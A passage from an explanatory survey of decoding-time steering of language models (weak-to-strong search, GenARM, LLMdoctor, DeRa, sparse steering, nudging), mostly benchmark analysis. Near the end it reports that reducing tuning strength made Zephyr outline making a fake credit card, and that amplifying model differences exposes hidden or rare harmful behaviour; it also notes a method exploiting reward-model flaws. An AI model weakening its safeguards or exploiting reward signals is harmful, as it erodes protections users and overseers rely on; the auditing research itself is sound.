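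A partial repeat of the experiment gives a better idea of the noise. In their experiments on Integrated Value Guidance, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original search, steered Llama 2 70B Chat with the same Tülu pair and search settings. The score rose again, from 16.9% to 18.6%, but the gain was only 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 in the first experiment.

### What the extra samples buy

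On average, search raised the scores in the table by 3.6 points and best-of-$N$ raised them by 1.8, so about half of the benefit of search came from using the small pair to choose among complete answers. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the Zephyr pair, the share was nearly 90%, perhaps because the long chunks in that test gave the search few chances to intervene.

Best-of-$N$ is also a form of weak guidance, since a pair of small models chooses the response. Its gains support the claim that a weak guide can help a stronger model, and the further 1.7 points measure the advantage of choosing earlier and more often. Extra computation without a guide seems to help very little, since beam search over the Llama models' own probabilities changed their scores by at most a point.

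However, a developer willing to generate 4 or 16 samples could also use a better judge to choose among them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a separately trained scorer, based on a published reward model built on Llama 3. Their full method, Integrated Value Guidance, uses the Tülu pair to reweight each token and the scorer to choose among chunks. They tried the parts separately on Llama 2 70B Chat:

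| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 16.9 |
| Token reweighting with the pair | 16.1 |
| Search with the pair | 18.6 |
| Reweighting and search, both with the pair | 17.4 |
| Best-of-$N$ with the trained scorer | 18.7 |
| Search with the trained scorer | 19.3 |
| Reweighting with the pair, search with the scorer | 20.7 |

Simple best-of-$N$ with the trained scorer did as well as the more elaborate search with the small pair. Most of the full method's gain came from the scorer. Reweighting lowered the score when used alone but raised it by 1.4 points when added to the search with the scorer, a difference small enough to be noise.

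The full method produced larger gains on newer targets. Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 19.5% to 26.5% and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct from 25.6% to 33.8%, again without intervals. These gains are larger than those of weak-to-strong search but less surprising, because the scorer came from a newer model family than any of the targets, and even the small Llama 3 8B Instruct outscores Llama 2 70B Chat on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues also found that reweighting added much more time than the search did, and suggest that search alone may be more practical.

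### GenARM and the choice of opponent

A guide that scores single tokens removes the need to generate multiple samples. Xu and colleagues tested GenARM by using a 7B guide to steer Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. The guide was trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. At each size, they compared the steered model with the published version of the same model tuned by DPO on UltraFeedback. The other baselines were ARGS and best-of-16, both using an ordinary 7B reward model trained on the same data.

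The AlpacaEval comparison replaced the usual opponent with Tülu 2 7B, the smallest of the models before preference tuning. Against this opponent, GenARM scored higher than DPO at 7B, nearly matched DPO at 13B, and closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned and DPO-tuned models at 70B. It also scored higher than both other steering methods at every size.

The results changed when GPT-4 was the opponent. GenARM closed just over 60% of the 70B gap in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than GenARM, and even than the DPO-tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which raises its win rate under the length correction. GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons at every size on both measures, which supports their conclusion that GenARM is better. But the reversal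 against GPT-4 shows that the length of the opponent's answers can determine which method leads, even after a correction designed to remove that effect.

At 70B, both the target and the DPO-tuned model ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory. This affects both sides of the comparison, though not necessarily equally.

A separate test used a 7B guide with a 7B target, so the results reflect the quality of the method rather than the weakness of a guide smaller than the target. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Against DPO, GenARM won 48.0% of comparisons, tied 6.9% and lost 45.1%, for a score of 51.4% if a tie counts as half a win. The published margin of error, about a third of a point, is too small to include the effect of which prompts were sampled, which alone gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. The test therefore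 doesn't show a difference between GenARM and DPO, but GenARM clearly beat ARGS and Transfer-Q, scoring 69% against each.

### How LLMdoctor turns responses into token rewards

GenARM is trained only on which of two complete responses people preferred, so training has to divide the credit among the tokens. *LLMdoctor* tries to identify the important tokens before it trains the guide. It runs one frozen model over the responses in a preference dataset twice, with different instructions. The first prompt asks for accurate, thorough help. The second creates "LazyBot", an assistant that starts with 50 points and loses points for giving explanations, examples or suggestions.

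The importance of a token depends on how differently the model rates it under the two prompts. If token $t$ has probability $p_t^{\text{help}}$ under the first prompt and $p_t^{\text{lazy}}$ under the second, the gap is

$$\Delta_t = \left|\log\frac{p_t^{\text{help}}}{p_t^{\text{lazy}}}\right|$$

The program divides each gap by the average gap in that response to get $\hat\Delta_t$, then computes an importance score $S_t = \tanh(\hat\Delta_t/\tau)$, which lies between 0 and 1. A token scoring above a threshold $\theta$ gets the reward $+S_t$ if it appears in a preferred response and $-S_t$ if it appears in a rejected one. All other tokens get zero. The experiments set both $\tau$ and $\theta$ to 0.5. For a four-token response with an average gap of 1, this gives:

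| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two prompts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Importance | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Reward in a preferred response | 0 | 0 | +0.83 | +1.00 |
| Reward in a rejected response | 0 | 0 | −0.83 | −1.00 |

At these settings, a token gets a reward if its gap is more than about 27% of the response's average, so the filter is fairly permissive.

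The scheme keeps neutral words such as "the" from receiving credit, but it doesn't measure whether a token is good. Taking the absolute value discards which prompt made the token more likely, and the sign of the reward comes from the label for the whole response. A detailed but false sentence in a preferred response therefore gets a positive reward, and a useful sentence in a rejected response gets a negative one. Since LazyBot's main fault is brevity, the gap probably measures elaboration more than accuracy or safety.

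### Training the doctor

The second stage trains the small "doctor" model $\hat\pi$ on these rewards. It borrows from generative flow networks, a method for training a model to produce objects in proportion to their rewards. One can picture a fixed amount of water entering at the prompt and dividing at every possible next token. The flow through a partial response $s_t$ is

$$F(s_t) = Q(s_t)\,V(s_t)$$

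where $Q$ is a positive weight based on the token rewards so far and $V$ is an estimate of the response's prospects that the doctor learns during training. The probability of continuing from one point to a later one should equal the share of the flow that goes that way:

$$\prod_{k=m}^{n-1}\hat\pi(y_{k+1}\mid s_k) = \frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)}$$

Training penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides for every stretch of every response. A response of 100 tokens has 5,050 such stretches, which *LLMdoctor* presents as a much richer signal than one label per response. But the stretches are not independent, because if the equation holds for each of the 100 single steps, it also holds for every longer stretch. The extra terms therefore mostly change how training weights its errors.

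The equation alone also doesn't tie the doctor to the preferences, because for any doctor, some choice of $V$ makes both sides equal. The paper's proof of diversity adds the condition that the flow of a finished response equals its reward. A perfectly trained doctor then writes each response with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the single best one. A second penalty, with one tenth of the weight, applies unless $V$ rates a token with a higher reward above an alternative by a set margin.

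During generation, the program combines the two models with GenARM's formula at a guidance strength of 0.8, so any difference in results should come from the guide's training.

That training made a clear difference in a 7B test on 300 of the same kind of dialogue prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. With ties counted as half a win, *LLMdoctor* scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM, while GenARM scored 52.3% against DPO. Without the flow penalty, *LLMdoctor*'s score against DPO fell to 53.2%, and without the threshold for token rewards it fell to 56.6%. Replacing the whole scheme with a simple prediction of log-probability differences lowered it to 52.8%, about GenARM's level. The diversity results are harder to interpret because the paper reports 0.47 in one place and 0.88 in another for what appears to be the same configuration.

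### A half-point lead over direct tuning

In the best-known result from *LLMdoctor*, a 7B doctor steered Tülu 2 70B to a length-controlled win rate of 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for a 70B model tuned directly with DPO. The token rewards came from the 7B Tülu model, so preparing the guide did not involve the 70B model.

The steered model's win rate was 82.5% and the DPO-tuned model's was 82.0%, a difference equivalent to four prompts out of 805. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates against the same opponent imply that the steered model would beat the DPO-tuned one 50.9% of the time. The result is good evidence that the two performed about equally on this test, but not that steering was better.

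Even the finding of equal performance depends on the test. The opponent was again Tülu 2 7B before preference tuning, which wins only 9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Two models can both beat such a weak opponent easily and still differ on harder comparisons. GenARM's share of the gap shrank when Xu and colleagues switched the opponent to GPT-4, and the same could happen here. The strength of the DPO baseline is also uncertain. The settings listed for the baselines include LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original model fixed, whereas GenARM's comparison used the DPO models published by Tülu's developers.

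Both methods can also combine separate guides for helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu and colleagues steered Alpaca 65B with two such 7B guides and could smoothly adjust the balance between the two aims, but they lacked the resources to tune a 65B model for comparison. At 7B, GenARM balanced the two aims better than averaging the weights of separately tuned models did, and about as well as retraining with reinforcement learning for each balance.

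### Large gains on untuned targets

Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small model drafts the opening, has much larger published gains because its targets started much lower. Song and colleagues paired their 3B drafting model, Pilot-3B, with three untuned models and used the standard AlpacaEval setup, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and judge:

| Target | Unsteered | Best-of-$N$ | Prompt with examples | Weak-to-Strong Decoding |
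|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 23.3 |

The third baseline, URIAL, puts carefully written example answers in the prompt. The margins over URIAL are 12 to 14 points, far too large to be sampling noise. Results on two other benchmarks of general requests are consistent with this. On Arena-Hard, for example, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 3.5 to 15.9.

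A model fully tuned by a company is a more demanding comparison. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4% without steering in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, while drafting with the untuned version of the same model scored 20.1%. The scores come from two papers that may have used different generation settings, but the 14-point gap suggests that drafting recovered perhaps half of what Meta's tuning added.

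The main results also don't include Pilot-3B on its own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the text it writes. In a test on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain from drafting grew with the size of the target, which is some evidence that the small model's text isn't the only source of the gain.

This is the only study in this section that checked for losses in mathematics and programming. Preference tuning had made Pilot-3B worse at both, but using it as a guide did not make the targets worse. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems stayed at 82.2% for Llama 3 70B and rose from 82.6% to 85.5% for Gemma 2 27B. On HumanEval, the three targets each solved two to five more of the 164 problems. Song and colleagues attribute this to the targets' unchanged weights and to the early switch to the target on mathematics problems. The early switch also limits how much a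 better guide can help. Pilot-3B solves 77.3% of the arithmetic problems, but it raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy only from 33.6% to 39.1%.

### Whose preferences the guides learned

All the judges in these experiments are language models, and most of the guides learned from language models' preferences. The Zephyr and Tülu pairs, GenARM's guide and the doctor in the 70B experiment all learned from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo. A guide trained on GPT-4's ratings therefore steers the target toward answers that a closely related judge rates highly.

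Zhou and colleagues also scored their answers with two reward models, UltraRM and Starling. Search scored highest on both in every case except Llama 2 70B Chat with the Tülu pair, where emulated fine-tuning scored higher on both although search had the better win rate. But both reward models were trained largely on GPT-4's judgements, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Pilot-3B's training responses also came partly from stronger models, tuned ones with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and a separate reward model chose the preferred responses. The guides in these studies write weak responses themselves, but their preferences come from much stronger models. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 score between 30% and 38% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the strongest target that Zhou and colleagues steered. Their results therefore show that a small model can transfer a strong model's preferences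 to another strong model, which is useful in practice, but not that a weak supervisor's own judgement would be good enough.

The benchmark agrees closely with human votes, but this does not fully establish that people would like the steered answers. Dubois and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.98 across 38 ordinary chatbots that differed widely in quality. A method that selects text that a GPT-4-trained guide scores highly could gain a few points from the judge for features that people don't value, and this would be hard to detect from the overall ranking of chatbots.

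## Experiments that compare a model with its own earlier version

Developers have to choose the KL penalty $\beta$ before they tune a model, and they usually find a good value by training several models with different penalties and comparing them. A developer who has one tuned model and its reference model can also combine the two while generating text, without a smaller guide model.

### Changing the KL penalty after training

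Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this method DeRa. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the ideal tuned model for penalty $\beta$, and suppose the developer wants the model that a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$ in the formula for the optimum raises the reward factor to the power $\lambda$:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)^{\lambda}$$

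The developer may not know the reward, but by the implicit reward identity, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $Z(x)$ times the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. The factor $Z(x)^\lambda$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

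One tuned model and its reference therefore determine the ideal model for every other penalty. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between weaken the effect of tuning, as a higher penalty would, and values above 1 strengthen it. In the earlier two-response example, the tuned model gave the responses probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these become 0.622 and 0.378. With $\lambda = 2$, they become 0.881 and 0.119, exactly what training with half the penalty would give.

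In practice, the program works token by token and applies the softmax function to

$$\lambda\, z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

DeRa is token-level reweighting with the reference model as the target and $\lambda$ as the guidance strength, so it is exact when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1 and approximate at other values. The derivation also assumes training reached the optimum for $\beta$. Liu and colleagues therefore compared DeRa with models they retrained at the corresponding penalties.

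### How closely it matches retraining

The first test of DeRa used a small summarisation model and an artificial reward for summaries of a certain length. DeRa and the retrained models received similar rewards and produced summaries with similar length distributions. As $\lambda$ rose, both received higher rewards but wrote worse summaries, because a model can easily reach the right length without summarising anything.

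The second test used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues tuned a model with $\beta = 0.1$ and varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. Some values of $\lambda$ above 1 beat the original tuned model, and models retrained at those penalties beat it too. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models generally agreed, even at high $\lambda$. But as $\lambda$ grew, the two differed more in how often they gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability.

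The most useful result came from Zephyr 7B. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, was near its peak at $\lambda = 1$ and almost as high at 0.5. Liu and colleagues guessed that the weaker setting would preserve more of the mathematical ability that tuning had damaged, so they retrained the model with twice the original penalty:

| Model | MT-Bench | Arithmetic word problems | TruthfulQA |
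|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| Original Zephyr, $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |
| Retrained, $\beta = 0.2$ | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |

Retraining with the new penalty recovered almost three-quarters of the lost arithmetic score with little loss in conversational ability. DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, but the developers used it only to choose the penalty, so the retrained model runs at normal speed. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to image diffusion models, also to choose the penalty.

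A later experiment suggests that DeRa does not always predict the result of retraining. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5 7B with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 25.2%, which DeRa at $\lambda = 2$ raised to 36.5%. In a separate test of training settings, they retrained the model at $\beta = 0.005$, the penalty that $\lambda = 2$ is supposed to imitate, and it scored only 26.9%. Halving the penalty probably changed little because training stopped well short of the optimum, whereas DeRa doubles the log-ratio however far training got. In such cases, DeRa may work better than the retrained model, but it is a poor guide to which penalty to use.

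### Going further than training did

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gain for Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.2% to 28.6%. Two smaller models appeared to get worse with $\lambda = 2$. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 11.4% to 4.5%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 8.4% to 4.5%. However, the paper gives these two models identical scores at $\lambda = 2$ on both versions of the AlpacaEval win rate, which looks like a copying error. On Arena-Hard, the 3B model improved from 11.6% to 19.8%, while the 1.5B model got worse.

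They also removed the cost of running two models by training the reference model to imitate the combined predictions. Their reference was a 1.5B reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the tuned version was DeepScaleR, which other developers had made from it using 3,800 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The imitation took only 200 training steps for each value of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
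|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 30.0% | 80.2% | 4,699 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 3,734 |
| 1 (DeepScaleR) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 3,030 |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 2,982 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 2,897 |
| 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 2,844 |
| 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 2,713 |

DeepScaleR's training had made the answers both shorter and more accurate. Exaggerating the change kept shortening them, but accuracy stopped improving and then fell. The peak, at $\lambda = 1.5$, had only nine more correct answers out of 240 than DeepScaleR, so that gain may be noise, but the decline at high $\lambda$ is clearer.

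*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why extrapolation can work. It studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and finds that most token log-probabilities change at a nearly constant rate during training. Extending the line between the logits of two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can therefore predict the logits of a later one. The formula is the same as DeRa's, but the argument doesn't depend on a KL penalty or an optimal model.

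The extrapolated model beat ordinary training on all four benchmarks, averaging 46.7% compared with 44.8%. The largest relative gain was in programming, from 17.9% to 19.8%. But in another of the paper's comparisons, ordinary training scored 28.6% in programming after 1,200 steps, so extrapolation may have recovered only a little of what later training had lost. Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the weights themselves, starting from steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked when the weights were extrapolated to about step 900, equivalent to $\lambda = 3$, and then fell. They attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

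### Choosing tokens by the ratio alone

As $\lambda$ increases, DeRa converges on the token whose probability tuning raised by the largest factor. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, go straight to this limit, but consider only tokens that the tuned model finds plausible:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}_\kappa(s)} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}, \qquad \mathcal{V}_\kappa(s) = \Big\{v : \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid s) \ge \kappa \max_u \pi_{\text{tuned}}(u\mid s)\Big\}$$

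They set $\kappa$ to 0.1, the same value as in contrastive decoding. Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and the reference model gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.01. The ratios of tuned to reference probability are 0.83, 1.5 and 4. The third token has the highest ratio, but its probability under the tuned model is below the cut-off of 0.05 (0.1 × 0.50), so the method picks the second. Greedy decoding from the tuned model would pick the first, which tuning had made less likely.

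Even a perfectly tuned model inherits the reference model's preferences, which is the argument for ignoring them. If the reference model gives a worse response a probability of 0.9 and a better one 0.1, and their rewards differ by 1, then tuning with $\beta = 1$ still gives the worse response a probability of 0.77. The ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's ranks the better response first. But the reference model's preferences also keep text grammatical, and without the cut-off the method usually produced degenerate text.

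Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion, using six preference datasets. They tuned each model with DPO on a tenth of the training data. For four of the datasets, they scored answers with a reward model trained on all the training data, and for the other two they used published reward models. They compared the method with greedy decoding from the untuned and tuned models, the better of two sampled answers according to a weaker reward model, and emulated fine-tuning with the untuned model as the target. This last baseline uses DeRa's formula with a strength setting of 4.

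Alignment-Aware Decoding earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. They also ran a small human study and tested OLMo 2, whose developers publish the versions before and after DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the method won:

| Opponent | Llama 3B, reward model | Llama 3B, human raters | OLMo 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, greedy | 74% | 71.7% | 93.9% |
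| Tuned, greedy | 72% | 58.7% | 75.2% |
| Best of two | 74% | 73.5% | 65.2% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 68% | 70.8% | 55.8% |

The human study had only 502 judgements, so the margin over greedy decoding from the tuned model is uncertain. With Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, tuned on the Nectar dataset, the method's output beat the tuned model's greedy output in 84% of comparisons when scored by the reward model, but in only 44% when judged by GPT-4. The method probably exploited features that the reward model overrated, which is a reason for caution about the reward scores.

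The method needs the untuned version of the same model. When Berdoz and colleagues instead subtracted the logits of a generic chat model from those of the tuned 8B model, the average reward on the Skywork dataset fell from 19.3 to 13.1 with a 1B chat model and 10.9 with a 3B one. Both scores are below the 13.6 for greedy decoding.

The method's results also depended on the type of tuning. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When DPO adjusted all the weights of 1B and 3B models, the method's lead shrank, and it came first in 8 of 12 combinations. Emulated fine-tuning beat it in three of the others. With models tuned by reinforcement learning, the method did well on two datasets but scored 3.0 on Skywork, where greedy decoding scored 7.2. On a single GPU, the method generated text at about half the normal speed.

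The method can also produce training data, which avoids that overhead. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again on pairs of answers, labelling the method's answers as preferred and ordinary samples from the tuned model as rejected. With greedy decoding, the better of two versions of the retrained model won 62.0% of comparisons with the original on UltraFeedback and 62.9% on the Argilla dataset. After a second round, these figures fell to 49.9% and 38.4%.

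### Blending several tuned versions

A developer can also tune one starting model separately for several aims and combine the results. If the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the ideal model for the weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the version tuned for reward $i$. The reference model drops out. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply this formula one token at a time. They tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the combination earned 12.8% more reward overall than a model made by averaging the three versions' parameters. It did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour, but retraining requires a new model for every balance.

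Choosing the weights can be difficult. Shi and colleagues combined a 7B coding model with two 13B chat models, a case the theory does not cover because the three did not share a starting model. With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it solved 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

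### What an earlier version can supply

Where tuning did not change the model's predictions, the ratio between the two versions' probabilities is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power, so no value of $\lambda$ can add a preference that tuning never taught. A developer can, however, teach the model an unwanted change and then reverse it with a negative $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues trained an added layer to make a 7B reasoning model answer briefly, then used a negative $\lambda$ to make it reason for longer. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by nearly 4%.

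Reducing the effect of tuning also weakens its safeguards. When Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card, it refused at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 1/6$ it voiced disapproval and then gave a general overview. At $\lambda = 10$ it still warned against the crime, but its sentences were becoming incoherent.

Amplification strengthens everything a model learned in tuning, including mistakes. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tuned a 1B Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The tuned model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification equivalent to $\lambda = 1.3$, it did so about once in 30. This is weaker than the $\lambda = 2$ that improved benchmark scores, so a developer could raise a model's win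 rate while also making a rare fault common.

Goodfire uses this effect to find faults before a model's release. In another test, it amplified the change from the first 5% of a reinforcement learning run. The amplified model complied with a harmful request once in 25 attempts, while the unamplified model at that stage refused all 50,000 times. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied once in 100 attempts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies the logit differences between a tuned model and its base to expose hidden behaviour. *Diff Mining* lists the tokens that tuning made more or less likely. This list can reveal what a model learned, even when it is computed on text unrelated to the model's training.

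## Studies of when and why guidance fails

Guidance changes only a minority of the tokens in a typical answer. If the guide's signal is wrong at one of those tokens, the target model continues from the mistake. Researchers who study failures therefore examine where guidance takes effect and how accurate a guide's scores are on text unlike its training data.

### A few tokens carry most of the change

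Mitchell and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of their small tuned model and the steered combination using total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their example answer, the distance was small for most tokens and very large for a few. The two distributions differ only by what the large model adds, so its knowledge also affects the answer mainly at those few tokens.

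Liu and colleagues measured the guide's contribution by comparing Llama 2 13B with and without proxy-tuning. For each token that the steered model ranked first, they recorded how much steering had raised its probability. In solutions to arithmetic problems, the average rise was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 to the right, so the guide contributed more to setting up calculations than to producing their results. Steering also has less room to raise probabilities on the right, because a model that has just written "16 − 3 =" probably already gives 13 a high probability.

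On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most were mostly from stock phrases, such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues take both results as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style.

### Steering only at uncertain points

If few positions matter, a program could intervene only at those. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested this with a value model, which estimates from unfinished text how good the finished response will be. The program intervenes only at selected positions, where it multiplies the probability of each of the target's ten most likely tokens by $e^{\beta V}$. Here $V$ is the estimated value after adding the token, and $\beta$ is the guidance strength.

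The program selects positions by entropy, a measure of how widely the target spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.3 when one token has a probability of 0.95 and ten others share the rest equally. It is 1.6 when five tokens are equally likely. Steering usually worked best with an entropy threshold of about 1. Hu and colleagues also tried selecting positions at random, by closeness to the start, and by patterns in the model's attention, but entropy was the most reliable criterion. Steering only the start of the response worked well on harmful requests, where most uncertain positions come early, but worse on general ones.

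Results usually peaked when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10 on 100 general requests from AlpacaEval and 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI:

| Target and benchmark | Unsteered | Every token steered | Selected tokens steered | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, general | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
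| Qwen3 4B, general | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |

Selective steering clearly beat full steering, which steers every token, only for Qwen3 4B on general requests. In the other comparisons the two were about equal, which still favours selective steering because it runs the value model less often. Raising the guidance strength $\beta$ made both Qwen models worse on general requests under full steering, while selective steering could use higher values and score better.

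The value models in these tests were as large as their targets and had learned from an 8B reward model, so the results are limited evidence about weak guides. Another test used smaller value models, with a 4B model steering Qwen3 8B and 14B and a 3B model steering Llama 3.1 8B. With these guides, it was often best to steer an even smaller share of tokens. This is probably because a weaker guide makes more errors, and steering a token the target already had right can only do harm.

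A comparison by Fei and colleagues also supports this. Nudging, which intervenes only where the target model is uncertain, averaged 58.0% over 11 tasks with Llama 2, compared with 53.2% for proxy-tuning, which adjusts every token. The averages were 70.9% and 61.2% with Gemma 2. But the methods also differ in what they do at each position, so the gap isn't due only to selectivity.

### Guides that misjudge unfinished text

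ARGS and *Transfer Q*, which rely on reward models for finished responses, made Qwen3 1.7B's responses to general requests worse when Hu and colleagues ran them on every token. The model's score from a separate reward model fell from 1.81 to −9.57 with ARGS and to −2.94 with *Transfer Q*. On harmful requests, its score rose from −6.47 to −3.51 with ARGS and to −4.52 with *Transfer Q*, so a developer who tested only for safety would have missed the loss on general requests.

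Training a model on unfinished text doesn't fully solve the problem. A common approach teaches the model to predict the final reward from every partial response, but Hu and colleagues found that the predicted values depend on the first few words and barely change after that. They instead required only that the values along a response average to its reward. This doesn't determine how the reward is divided among tokens, a weakness Gao and colleagues found in implicit rewards, so Hu and colleagues checked whether the division made sense.

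The researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into good responses. When the phrase came halfway through, their Qwen-based model scored it 4.80 standard deviations below the surrounding text on one dataset, compared with 1.28 for a model trained the usual way. When it came at the start, the model trained the usual way gave the larger drop, 5.23 compared with 2.09. On general requests, using the new model to steer every token raised Qwen3 1.7B's score to 5.53, compared with 3.13 using the model trained the usual way.

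### Pairs of models that don't work together

*To Intervene or Not* tests nudging across nine combinations of guide and target. The guides were tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and the targets were untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The six benchmarks covered arithmetic, general knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and two kinds of safety prompt.

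The results varied widely. When the small Qwen model guided the large one, performance fell on all six benchmarks. The other two families did about as well within the family as across families. The table gives accuracy on 100 questions per benchmark for six of the pairs. BlendIn is the paper's proposed remedy:

| Guide and target | Arithmetic: unguided | Nudging | BlendIn | TruthfulQA: unguided | Nudging | BlendIn |
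|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | 11% | 27% | 31% | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemma, Llama | 11% | 59% | 60% | 58% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, Llama | 11% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen, Gemma | 32% | 54% | 56% | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| Llama, Gemma | 32% | 67% | 67% | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemma, Gemma | 32% | 66% | 66% | 40% | 43% | 43% |

All six pairs gained on arithmetic, by 16 to 48 points, but all three guides lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA, by 7 to 13 points. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the individual losses are uncertain. Despite its gain on arithmetic, Llama guided by the small Qwen model did only half as well as the small Qwen model alone, which solved 53% of the problems.

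*To Intervene or Not* argues that nudging's probability cut-off, here 0.4, tests whether the target is uncertain but not whether the guide is any better. Both models may do poorly at the same point. If the guide supplies a bad word, the target has to continue from unfamiliar text, which makes it uncertain again and triggers even more guidance.

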